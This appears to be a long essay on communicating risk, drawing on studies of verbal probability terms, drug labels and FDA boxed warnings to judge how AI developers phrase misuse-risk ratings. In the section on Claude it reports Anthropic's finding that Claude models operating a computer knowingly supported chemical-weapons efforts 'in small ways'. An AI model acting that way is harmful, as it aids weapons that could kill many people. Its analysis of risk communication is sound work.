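The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also defines its probability terms with numbers. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested these terms on 223 people at the University of Illinois. Participants read 13 sentences from a climate report, a few slightly altered, and estimated what probability the report's writers meant.

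One group saw only the words. A second could open the official table of definitions with a click. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each word, either the official range or a narrower one. The table helped only a little, raising the share of responses that fell fully within the official ranges from 6% to 14%. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, with 41% of best estimates falling outside the official range, compared with 53% in the groups that saw no numbers in the text. This is a problem for AI developers who define a level in one document and use it in another, because few readers will look up the definition, and looking it up may not help much.

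Readers tend to interpret extreme probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. The typical estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% when the sentence gave no numbers and 17% when it did, which is still well above the 10% limit that participants had in front of them. Part of the error may come from confusing double negatives in some of the sentences, such as one stating that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent.

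Budescu's group later repeated the experiment with about 11,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most of them read "very likely" as about 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Putting numbers beside the most extreme words doubled the share of correct readings. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) also recommended moving the official boundaries closer to ordinary usage. When the researchers derived new boundaries from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones, about 40% of the answers matched, compared with 26% under the official definitions.

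The climate studies seem to favor printing words and numbers together, while the drug studies seem to favor numbers alone. These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Budescu and colleagues found that adding numbers to words helped readers, but they had no group that saw numbers alone. In a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues describe, adding a frequency word to a numerical band hurt understanding by raising the estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, significantly for four of them. A developer that wants to keep its rating word should therefore print a range beside it, but the range alone may work better.

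### Why "unlikely" can sound like "ignore this"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but lead readers to react differently. Negative wording such as "unlikely" draws attention to the chance that something won't happen, while positive wording such as "a small probability" draws attention to the chance that it will. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, compared the two styles in a role-playing experiment. People who read the positive wording more often took a precaution that turned out to be necessary. Participants also trusted the positive wording more, although they found the negative wording more useful for making a decision.

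Negative wording can also make the science look weaker. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 802 British participants read an IPCC forecast about warming of 3 °C and estimated how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the forecast called this warming "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability", and 62 when it gave a probability of 10–33%. The groups hardly differed in how much they worried about climate change, but in another experiment, people who read "unlikely" worried less.

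So a word for a low risk can cause both errors that a developer wants to avoid. A reader may greatly overestimate the risk and still conclude that there is no need to act.

### The drug facts box

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch designed the drug facts box, which replaces words with a table of the rates of benefits and side effects among people who did and did not take a drug. They tested it in two randomized trials in 2009, which Wiencke describes in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In the first trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one clearly better than the other. Of those who also got the boxes, 70% recognized that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of those who got the small print that usually accompanies such advertisements.

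The second trial was about drugs to prevent heart disease. It had 219 participants, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. Among participants who saw the box, 72% correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These differences are huge, but the box had an advantage because the small print left out much of the information people needed to answer. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, removed this advantage by giving 2,305 British adults the same facts in either a table or ordinary text. The table still improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the table did better than about 65% of those with the text. Six weeks later,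 the difference in recall was only 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the benefit in 2009 therefore probably came from providing the numbers, and less from the layout.

Brick and colleagues found no difference in trust or in the treatment people would recommend to a relative. Both treatments had advantages and drawbacks and neither choice was wrong, so this result doesn't count against the table. But it means that better understanding doesn't necessarily change what people do.

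An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended that the agency require the box, but the one-page patient sheet that the FDA proposed in 2023 doesn't have to state the size of any risk or benefit. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* (Krishnamurti, White and colleagues, 2025) tested such a sheet for mifepristone, a drug for abortion and miscarriage, against a version with numbers and against the manufacturer's longer leaflet. Each of the 311 participants read one of the three.

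| Average score | Manufacturer's leaflet | FDA's proposed sheet | Same format with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (out of 5) | 3.63 | 4.21 | 4.25 |
| Facts found in all three (out of 7) | 5.50 | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| Size of risks and benefits (out of 3) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 2.74 |
| Perceived strength of the evidence (out of 5) | 3.77 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

As expected, people who had seen the numbers answered questions about them better. They also did better on facts that all three documents contained, and found the sheet just as easy to read. The last row shows that numbers also made the evidence look stronger. That may be fair for a drug that researchers have studied for decades, but AI developers would mislead readers if their number came from a few experts' guesses about a future attack.

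### The 1995 pill scare

A correct number can also frighten people if it lacks a baseline. In 1995, British news reports and letters to doctors warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Büchter and colleagues write that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The 100% was a relative increase. The absolute risk had risen by 0.014 percentage points, from roughly 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

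With a baseline risk p₀ and a new risk p₁, the two measures are

relative risk = p₁/p₀ and absolute increase = p₁ − p₀.

A relative risk of 2 can describe an increase from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000 or from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. Anyone deciding whether to stop taking a pill needs to know the absolute increase, and should also know the risks of stopping, which in this case included pregnancy.

Developers and researchers also often report AI uplift in relative terms. In the study that CSIS cites, people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If half of the people without the model succeeded, the model would raise the success rate from 50% to about 82%. If only 1% succeeded without it, the rate would rise to about 4.5%. The same result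 could therefore mean an extra 32 successes per 100 people or fewer than four. Developers should report the success rate in both groups, as drug trial reports do.

Absolute figures can cause complacency. An extra risk of 1 in 7,000 is small for one woman, who can weigh it against her other options. But if the chance that someone starts a pandemic rises by 1 in 7,000 per year, the expected losses could far exceed the cost of the safeguards against it. A label for catastrophic misuse therefore has to state how likely the harm is and how many people it could affect.

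### What patients learn from Medication Guides

Better numbers don't help readers who can't find them. Yang and colleagues report an audit of 185 Medication Guides. The leaflets averaged 1,923 words at a tenth- to eleventh-grade reading level, and the auditors rated only one as suitable for patients. In a test with 449 patients, the average comprehension score was 52.7%. Patients with low literacy scored 23.7 points lower than the others.

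Drug companies' own assessments give similar results. In the 66 assessments they submitted to the FDA, patients knew on average 63.8% of what they should have known about a drug's main risk. Only 20 assessments reached the 80% target. Patients did better when the drug also had a safety program with further requirements, but the surveys differed too much for a firm comparison.

Asking people how well they understand something is a poor substitute for testing them. In a national survey of 3,852 adults who had received a Medication Guide, 87% rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to understand.

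Many readers miss information because they never find the relevant passage. In a study of three European leaflets, people found only 75% of the topics they looked for, but understood about 90% of what they found. Redesigning the leaflets improved both figures. This problem is much worse in a system card or risk report of nearly 200 pages, which is a good reason to put a numbered reference next to each claim in the summary.

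Shorter documents can also help. In a randomized study of 1,397 adults, people who read either of two one-page designs understood the information better than people who read a four-page Medication Guide, but they were no better at applying it to a decision.

A high average score can also hide a dangerous gap in understanding. In a test of a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, 98% of 710 people understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. An AI label could fail in the same way if nearly everyone learned that the risk was low but many missed that this depended on the safeguards.

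### How to state that the evidence is weak

According to *Verbal probabilities*, organizations often use words instead of numbers to avoid seeming more precise than they are. This is a reasonable worry for AI developers, whose estimates rest on small trials and a lot of judgement. But a numerical range can express the same doubt and show how large it is. Budescu and colleagues found that people noticed the width of a range. Those who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ones themselves, and 39% of their answers fell within the official limits, compared with 22% for those who saw the wide ranges.

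Developers may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers who were told how uncertain a figure was noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less. The loss of trust was mostly confined to vague verbal statements of uncertainty and was smaller with a numerical range. The figures concerned matters such as unemployment and migration, and people may react differently to a company that is uncertain about the dangers of its own product, but the fear of losing trust is still a weak reason to leave out a range.

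A range doesn't show why the estimate is uncertain or how good the studies behind it are. Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the size of an effect. They rate certainty as high, moderate, low or very low for each outcome. They lower the rating if the studies are open to bias, have conflicting results or bear only indirectly on the question, if the estimates are imprecise, or if researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished.

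Yang and colleagues applied GRADE to their own review. They found that frequency words have a large effect on how big a risk seems, but rated the certainty as only moderate because perceived risk is not the same as harm to patients. They rated the certainty as very low for the claim that better leaflets make the use of medicines safer, because no study had directly measured errors or injuries. Researchers therefore don't know whether better leaflets improve safety.

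The reasons for lowering certainty apply well to evidence on AI misuse. Uplift trials use harmless stand-ins, so their evidence is indirect. Anthropic's early trials had eight to ten people per group, so their results are imprecise. Developers also choose which results to publish. A developer could name these weaknesses in one line next to its estimate. But it should avoid the bare word "low" for certainty, because readers who see "risk: low, certainty: low" may confuse the two or remember only one.

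### How people probably read the AI ratings

Neither the researchers who tested the impact assessment card nor those who built the AI risk dashboard asked participants how likely they thought a harm was. The drug and climate experiments included that question, so they are better, though indirect, evidence of how people understand the AI ratings.

"High" works well as an instruction to OpenAI's own staff, who have a written definition and a list of safeguards that go with it, but it is a poor description for the public. OpenAI uses it to describe what a model can do, while a newspaper reader may well take it to mean a high chance of an attack. In the English survey, "high chance" was in the same cluster as "common", which 81% of participants took to mean more than 1 in 10 when the side effect was mild. OpenAI could print the definition in the same sentence, note there that "High" is the lower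 of two levels, and state the remaining risk separately. Attaching a probability to the level wouldn't fix the problem, because the level doesn't measure one.

"Very low but not negligible" describes the size of a risk, so a range would help a great deal. Readers who interpret "very low" the way people interpreted "rare" would guess 10% or more. For novel weapons, Anthropic's August figures imply a risk between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, so such a guess would be at least five times the top of that range. The phrase may also draw attention both to why the harm wouldn't happen and to why it might. When Juanchich and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete a sentence stating that the likelihood of a flood was low, 86% chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen. Adding "not negligible" may correct this, or it may sound evasive.

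Readers may also disagree about which event a risk statement describes, as well as how likely it is. Budescu and colleagues therefore advise writers to define an event precisely before they attach a probability to it. A "catastrophic risk" could mean one attempted attack or a million deaths, over a year or over a decade.

The phrase "cannot rule out," which OpenAI used in August 2026 for GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, does not indicate how likely a risk is, because it is true of any probability above zero. It still lets a developer say that it lacks evidence of safety without claiming evidence of danger. The developer should add a rough range for the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and name the test that would narrow that range.

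### An experiment that could settle the question

A trial could largely resolve the disagreement about words, levels and numbers. Researchers would invent four findings about an AI model, one for each combination of larger or smaller risk and stronger or weaker evidence. They would present each finding in four formats: a level alone, a verbal rating alone, a verbal rating with a range, and a range with a separate statement of certainty. Each participant would read two findings, both in the same format.

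Participants would estimate the chance of harm, judge the strength of the evidence, and choose an action that fits their role, such as demanding more tests or adopting the model with extra checks. Journalists would also write a headline. A panel of experts who disagree about AI risk would set the range of acceptable answers before the trial. The four findings matter because a format that simply frightened everyone would look good if the researchers tested only a serious risk. The best format would make readers respond more strongly to the larger risk than to the smaller one, and notice when the evidence was weak.

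To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two formats, the researchers would need about 525 people per format, or 2,100 in all. They could recruit that many members of the public and perhaps that many business users, but they could hardly recruit that many regulators or journalists. With 100 people per format, the smallest difference they would have a 90% chance of detecting is about 0.46 standard deviations.

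If people who saw only the level chose equally sensible actions, supporters of risk categories would be right that most readers don't need the numbers. If the range and the statement of certainty led to better choices, developers would have little reason to publish the level alone. People in the trial might also understand more but decide no better, as happened with the one-page medication sheets. In that case, developers should focus less on how they describe the risk and more on telling each reader what to do about it.

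## Whether strong warnings lead to overreaction or neglect

Whether readers act sensibly on a warning doesn't depend only on whether they judge the risk correctly. Researchers can study how people respond to drug warnings because pharmacies and insurers record prescriptions before and after. In four well-known cases, use of the drug fell after the FDA warned of a risk or a large trial found one. It is much harder to tell whether use fell too far, because that depends on what happened to the people who went without the drug.

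### Montelukast and the interrupted time series

When the FDA announced the boxed warning for the asthma drug montelukast in March 2020, it advised doctors to decide case by case whether to use the drug for asthma. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, measured the response with an interrupted time series. In this method, researchers measure use at regular intervals, fit a trend line to the period before the warning, and extend the line to estimate what would have happened without it. A simple version is

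y = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

where y is use in month t, a the starting level, b the trend before the warning, and T the month of the warning. D is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards. The researchers estimate c, the sudden jump at the warning, and d, the change in trend. A plain before-and-after comparison would blame the warning for any decline that was already under way.

The data were insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022, covering roughly 600,000 to 750,000 patients with asthma each month. Before the warning, 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who weren't on montelukast started it each month. Immediately after the warning, that rate fell by 1.7, or nearly 30%, and it stayed down. The share of all patients taking the drug fell gradually, from 160 per 1,000 to about 152, a decline of 5%.

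Most people who were already taking montelukast therefore seem to have continued. This could be sensible, because someone who has taken a drug for years without psychiatric effects has less reason to stop than a new patient has to choose another treatment. But Shanmugam and colleagues also suggest that some patients and doctors never heard about the warning, and claims data can't show whether patients continued after considering the warning or because they didn't know about it.

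The method works only if nothing else changed at the same time, but the COVID-19 pandemic began in the same month. Shanmugam and colleagues checked other asthma drugs that patients don't inhale and found that their use kept growing, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the slow decline in total use. This comparison is weaker evidence about new prescriptions, which would fall most when people avoid the doctor. However, new prescriptions were still low two years later, long after the first disruption ended. The study did not measure whether anyone's asthma got worse, so it can't show whether the response was too strong.

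### Varenicline

The FDA approved varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, in May 2006. The agency first warned of suicidal thoughts and erratic behavior in November 2007, issued a public health advisory in February 2008, and added a boxed warning in July 2009.

Most of the fall in varenicline use came before the boxed warning. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) studied patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. In the year after the advisory, the number of patients using varenicline each quarter fell 68.7%, from 32,581 to 10,182. In the year after the boxed warning, it fell a further 18.5%. The boxed warning may have had less effect because most doctors who were going to react had already done so.

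In Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, prescriptions fell by only 38.0% in the year after the advisory. The VHA had faced a series of newspaper reports and a congressional hearing whose title described varenicline as "a suicide-inducing drug". It then issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess a patient's suicide risk before prescribing the drug. Desai and colleagues could not separate the effect of these measures from the effect of the FDA's warnings.

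In June 2016, a large randomized trial found no significant increase in psychiatric effects with varenicline compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo. The FDA removed the drug's boxed warning that December. Use in the Veterans Health Administration rose by 42.7% in the year after the trial, but at the end of 2018 it was still 42% below its 2008 peak.

Desai and colleagues estimate that if varenicline use at the VHA had stayed at its 2008 level, 20,544 more patients would have quit smoking by the end of 2016, which might have prevented 454 deaths. They admit that others may find this speculative. Many patients seem to have switched to nicotine replacement, which gained about 17,900 quarterly users in the year that varenicline lost about 22,400. A British study found no difference in deaths over two years between users of the two treatments.

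The FDA had good reason to warn people in 2008, when it had worrying reports and no trial large enough to confirm or rule out the psychiatric risk. The reaction in the VHA was probably still excessive, because that risk was unproven and smoking was known to be dangerous.

### Menopausal hormone therapy

In the 1990s, more than one in four American women took estrogen, alone or with another hormone, according to *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025). They took it for symptoms such as hot flashes, and on the assumption that it would also reduce heart disease and dementia. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a study of more than 26,000 women, linked two types of hormone pill to higher rates of stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, and the FDA put a boxed warning on all estrogen drugs.

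For women who took hormones to protect their hearts, stopping was a reasonable response, because the study contradicted their reason for taking them. Younger women with severe symptoms faced a different choice. A new analysis published in September 2025 found that estrogen-based drugs did not increase heart problems among women in their 50s but did among women in their 70s, with unclear evidence for women in their 60s. The same box also appeared on vaginal creams and tablets, which deliver much lower doses, so the warning was too broad for many of the women who read it. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, said he could counsel a patient for half an hour and she would still be frightened when she saw the warning.

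On 10 November 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings from more than 20 hormone products. The old wording would stay further down the label. The FDA kept a boxed warning that women with a uterus should not take estrogen alone, because it can cause cancer of the uterine lining.

Some doctors supported the change, but other experts objected to how the FDA made it. Commissioner Marty Makary had praised hormone therapy in a book before he took office. He did not consult the agency's standing advisory committees, whose meetings he called "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". Instead, he invited a dozen doctors and researchers, most of them strong supporters of the drugs. Many consulted for drugmakers or prescribed hormones in private practice.

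Officials also made large claims about the benefits. In Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*, Nanette Santoro, a lead researcher with the Women's Health Initiative, said that removing the warnings was good overall, but that the evidence doesn't support claims that hormones prevent heart disease or Alzheimer's disease. An agency that corrects an exaggerated risk by exaggerating the benefits may cause the opposite error. If the FDA had reached the same decision through a public meeting of independent advisers, critics would have had less reason to distrust it.

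### Antidepressants and young people

The longest dispute concerns antidepressants. In 2003, the FDA began warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior among young people taking these drugs. It ordered a boxed warning in October 2004 and extended it to young adults in 2007.

In the trials the FDA pooled, young people on an antidepressant had 1.95 times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior of those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in these trials died by suicide, but the Washington Post ran the headline "FDA confirms antidepressants raise children's suicide risk", which readers could easily take to mean deaths. The absence of deaths is only partly reassuring, because participants saw doctors often and most trials excluded people who were actively suicidal.

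The FDA meant the boxed warning to make doctors watch patients more closely, not to stop them from prescribing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a reply from the agency in its 2026 call to remove the warning. In that reply, the FDA explains that suicidal thoughts soon after a patient starts treatment may be a reaction to the drug. A doctor who mistakes them for untreated depression might raise the dose and make matters worse.

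By that standard, the warning seems to have failed. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) identified 34 studies of outcomes after the warning and relied on the 11 that met its criteria for reducing bias. Only one of the 11 measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Soumerai and colleagues urge caution on this point because there is so little research. The evidence of unintended effects is broader. According to The Hospitalist, visits to doctors for depression fell by 20–40% and antidepressant use by 20–50%. The review also found marked increases in drug poisonings and suicides after care declined.

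*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) is one of the most disputed studies in this debate. Soumerai was its last-named author, so the study and the review are not fully independent. Lu and colleagues ran an interrupted time series analysis of data from 2000 to 2010 on about 7.5 million members of 11 US health plans. They compared the second year after the warnings with a projection from the earlier trend.

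| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychotropic drugs | Poisonings with any drug | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Down 31.0% (0.70 percentage points) | Up 21.7% (2 per 100,000) | Up 13.9% | No change |
| 18–29 | Down 24.3% (1.22 points) | Up 33.7% (4 per 100,000) | No change | No change |
| 30–64 | Down 14.5% (1.62 points) | Up 5.2%, which could be chance | No change | No change |

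Lu and colleagues had intended the oldest group as a control because the warnings did not concern that age group, but antidepressant use fell in that group too.

### The dispute over suicide attempts

Lu and colleagues could not count suicide attempts directly because the health plans' records did not reliably show which injuries were deliberate. They counted poisonings with psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquilizers, as a proxy. The BMJ, the medical journal that published the study, printed seven critical letters. One of its editors describes them in *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014). Two of the critics had helped write the study that Lu and colleagues cited to validate the proxy.

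In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) defend the boxed warning and explain the problem with using poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. The proxy detects only about 40% of attempts. In the US part of the validation study, a third of the poisonings were not suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues had quoted the Canadian part, where the share was a fifth.

A proxy that misses most suicide attempts can still reveal a change, as long as it misses the same share every year. A change in the mix of poisonings is more worrying. Mark Olfson of Columbia University told PsychiatryOnline (2014) that accidental poisonings with stimulants had risen substantially, which might account for the increase. Among adolescents, there were two more poisonings per 100,000 than the roughly nine expected from the trend. If a third of those nine were not suicide attempts, a rough calculation suggests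 that poisonings that were not attempts would have had to rise about two thirds above their trend to explain the whole increase, and to double among young adults.

That would be a large change in two years, so the critics have not shown that the whole increase was accidental. But poisonings from all drugs combined did not rise among young adults, which is hard to reconcile with a large increase in suicide attempts. The increase was also small in absolute terms, at about 77 extra poisonings among 2.5 million young people.

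Spielmans and colleagues also object that antidepressant use barely changed, because it fell by less than one percentage point. Use did fall by less than a point among adolescents, but only about 2.2% of them would have taken the drugs without the warnings, so a fall to about 1.5% means that nearly one in three expected users did not take them. Among young adults, use fell by more than one point.

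The evidence on deaths is weaker. Spielmans and colleagues trace the claim that the box increased suicides to a 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues, which reported that youth suicides rose 14% from 2003 to 2004. The FDA ordered the box only in October 2004, although its advisories had begun a year earlier. Gibbons and colleagues expected a further rise in 2005, but the rate hardly changed. The Cato Institute cites a later estimate of 2,365 excess deaths among adolescents and 3,593 among young adults. That estimate assumes suicide rates would have kept falling after 2004 as they had in the 1990s. If the decline would have ended anyway, the excess would be much smaller.

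### What each side can show about cause

Spielmans and colleagues rely most on randomized trials. Because chance alone decides who gets the drug, these trials can show that antidepressants cause suicidal thoughts in some young people, but they can't show what a warning does. Time series can address that question, though they can't separate the effect of the FDA's warning from the effects of alarming news coverage or anything else that changed in 2003 and 2004. Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary also titled *Duty to Warn*, broadly support Spielmans and colleagues but note that the available data are mostly correlational. Goodman chaired the FDA committee that recommended the boxed warning.

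Both sides could therefore be right, because antidepressants may cause suicidal thoughts in a few patients while the warning may keep a larger number from treatment that would help them. The evidence that treatment fell is strong, because several well-designed studies agree. It is uncertain whether suicide attempts rose as a result, and even less certain whether deaths did.

The reaction may also have been temporary in some countries. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that Dutch and British use of common antidepressants changed during periods of intense news coverage between 2000 and 2010. The changes did not last, and use doubled over the decade.

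In October 2026, the British drug regulator announced a new boxed warning in antidepressant leaflets that directs patients to the information on suicidal thoughts (MHRA, 2026), a move in the opposite direction from the one American critics want. The regulator also expects companies to supply a card explaining how and when to get help, and says it does not want to discourage use. Six days later, Dawson and Pies (2026) argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that studies of individual patients point to a protective effect in adults and no increase in completed suicides among the young. These positions are compatible, since the British box only directs patients to information, and the regulator's chief safety officer urged patients not to stop treatment without first speaking to a health professional.

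### Warnings that people ignore

Many warnings have little effect. Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA risk communications, published between 1990 and 2010. Gaffney (2012), in *Study: FDA's Risk Communications and Warnings Not as Effective as Hoped*, reports that they found some communications had a strong and immediate impact, while many had a delayed impact or none. When the FDA asked for closer monitoring, use of the drug generally fell, but monitoring increased only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often affected others. The reaction to the antidepressant warnings was thus fairly typical. It combined overreaction and neglect, since some doctors avoided the drugs and those who still prescribed them apparently watched their patients no more closely than before.

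Doctors' response to a warning is hard to predict, even for similar drugs. Shanmugam and colleagues cite studies in which boxed warnings had no measurable effect on prescriptions of the antidepressant bupropion, or of the painkiller tramadol around surgery. Doctors prescribed fewer fluoroquinolone antibiotics after a warning about nerve damage, but not after a later one about tears in the aorta.

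Doctors seem to obey a prohibition more readily than a request for extra work. *Adherence to Black Box Warnings for Prescription Medications in Outpatients* (Lasser et al., 2006) found that only 0.7% of some 325,000 outpatients received a prescription that went against a boxed warning, for example because they also took a drug that interacts dangerously. This figure makes doctors' compliance look somewhat better than it was, because many of these patients took no drug with a relevant box. *FDA Drug Prescribing Warnings* (Wagner et al., 2006) examined treatments that patients should start only after a laboratory test, and found that in almost half of cases the patient had no such test.

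Warnings may work better when they include clear instructions. Regulators warned Scottish doctors in 2004 and again in 2009 about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence that prescribing fell because of the 2004 warning than because of the 2009 one. Its conclusion fits earlier research in which warnings were more effective when they specified what prescribers should do. But regulators also distributed the two warnings differently, so the wording may not fully explain the difference in their effects.

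Alert fatigue is another likely cause of neglect. People who see too many warnings, especially irrelevant ones, stop paying attention to them. Van der Sijs and colleagues, in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Many of these dismissals were probably correct, because the alerts often did not apply to the patient, but a doctor who keeps seeing irrelevant alerts may well dismiss a relevant one without reading it. Boxed warnings may have the same problem, since 626 drugs on the US market carry them. So may OpenAI's "High" rating, which customers can't use to choose between models if every leading model has it.

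Weak research methods can make reactions look stronger than they are. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a safety letter about a bladder drug, notes that studies with more robust designs tended to report smaller or mixed effects of regulatory action. Researchers also choose to study famous overreactions, so the four cases above probably exaggerate how strongly people react to a typical warning.

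### Two episodes with Claude

In February 2026, Axios warned in a headline that people could misuse Claude for "heinous crimes". Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in certain settings where they operated a computer, and found cases in which the models knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways". The article included the phrase "in small ways", but the headline did not. The article also described the risk as "low, but not negligible", although Anthropic had called it very low.

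Anthropic's rating mostly concerned harmful actions that models might take without any bad intent from their users, while the headline was about misuse by people. A reader who tried to reconcile the alarming headline with the low rating would have been comparing two different risks. Anthropic could have prevented some of this confusion by stating next to the finding which risk the rating covered.

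The episode shows how a headline can omit the words that limit a finding, much as the Washington Post's did in 2004. Showing that the public overreacted would also require evidence of what readers believed or did before and after the headline, such as whether customers stopped using Claude or dismissed the story.

In the second episode, Anthropic broadly blocked biology questions to Claude Fable 5, then loosened the block in August 2026. The filters sent blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, and the August update cut these "fallbacks" by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Constantin reports that the blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

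Filters for rare dangers nearly always block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million questions, it would block 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of its blocks would be mistakes, but the filter might still be worth having if a single successful attack could kill thousands of people.

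Many mistaken blocks are not enough to show that Anthropic overreacted. Anthropic says its alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filters. The broad block let people outside biology use Fable 5 in the meantime, and biologists could still get answers from Opus 5. But once Anthropic had more precise filters, keeping the old ones would have been hard to justify.

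The 85% figure also covers only one side of the trade-off. Anthropic checked that the new filters still generally block dangerous requests, but its announcement doesn't say how many they miss. And Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use it for much of their research.

Anthropic designed the block and decided when to loosen it, so the episode is weak evidence of how outsiders respond to a warning. The block is closer to the FDA's safety programs, which restrict who can get a drug, than to a boxed warning. The episode does show that a developer can correct an overly broad precaution quickly. Anthropic rewrote its filters in weeks, while the boxed warning on varenicline lasted more than seven years and most of the warnings on hormone therapy lasted 22 years. Anthropic could also undo its precaution by changing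 software, whereas the FDA had to wait for doctors and patients to regain confidence in varenicline.

### How to measure reactions to an AI warning

Anthropic could learn more from the August change with an interrupted time series study. It would count biology questions and completed tasks each week before and after the update, and do the same for a field whose filters had not changed. Outside biologists would grade a random sample of requests without knowing whether each came from before or after the change. Anthropic could then estimate how much legitimate work the update restored and how many dangerous requests it let through. The study couldn't measure the effect on actual attacks, because they are far too rare.

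This method won't work for most system cards because developers publish them on the day they release the model, so there is no earlier period when customers used the same model without the warning. A randomized trial would avoid that problem. The developer would give every new business customer the same facts about misuse but randomly choose how to present them. One group would see a prominent warning at the top, another the same warning with specific instructions, and a third the ordinary system card.

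After six months, an independent group would record which customers had adopted the model, added the recommended checks, or blocked harmless topics that their product needs. If 30% of customers normally add the checks, a trial with about 475 customers per group would have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and a large developer could recruit that many.

If the prominent warning drove some customers away without persuading the rest to add checks, it would have failed in the same way as the boxed warning on antidepressants. If customers in all three groups behaved alike, the warning would be too weak to affect behavior, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards that don't depend on anyone reading the label. The most useful result would be for instructions to lead more customers to add checks without reducing legitimate use.

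## Whether reports after release can correct the first assessment

A badly judged warning does less damage if someone corrects it soon, so how cautious a developer's first statement has to be depends partly on how quickly mistakes are found. If reports from real use reveal mistakes within weeks, the developer can publish a provisional rating and revise it. But regulators and customers would rely on a wrong rating for a year if the mistake went unnoticed that long.

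Drug regulators have to accept provisional labels because trials are too small to catch rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients, and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The trials have a 74% chance of including no cases. Once a million people have taken the drug, about 100 will have had liver failure.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, and counted how often the agency acted on new safety concerns. Of these drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such safety event. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. These figures show how often the FDA changed its assessment, which is not exactly how often the first one was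 wrong. For example, varenicline's 2009 boxed warning counts as an event, although the FDA later removed it.

### How the FDA finds a signal

Post-market surveillance means collecting and analyzing reports of harm after a product is on sale. Doctors and patients can report a suspected reaction to the FDA or to the drug's maker. The company must forward the reports it receives to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and isn't on the label. It must report the case even if it doubts that the drug caused the reaction.

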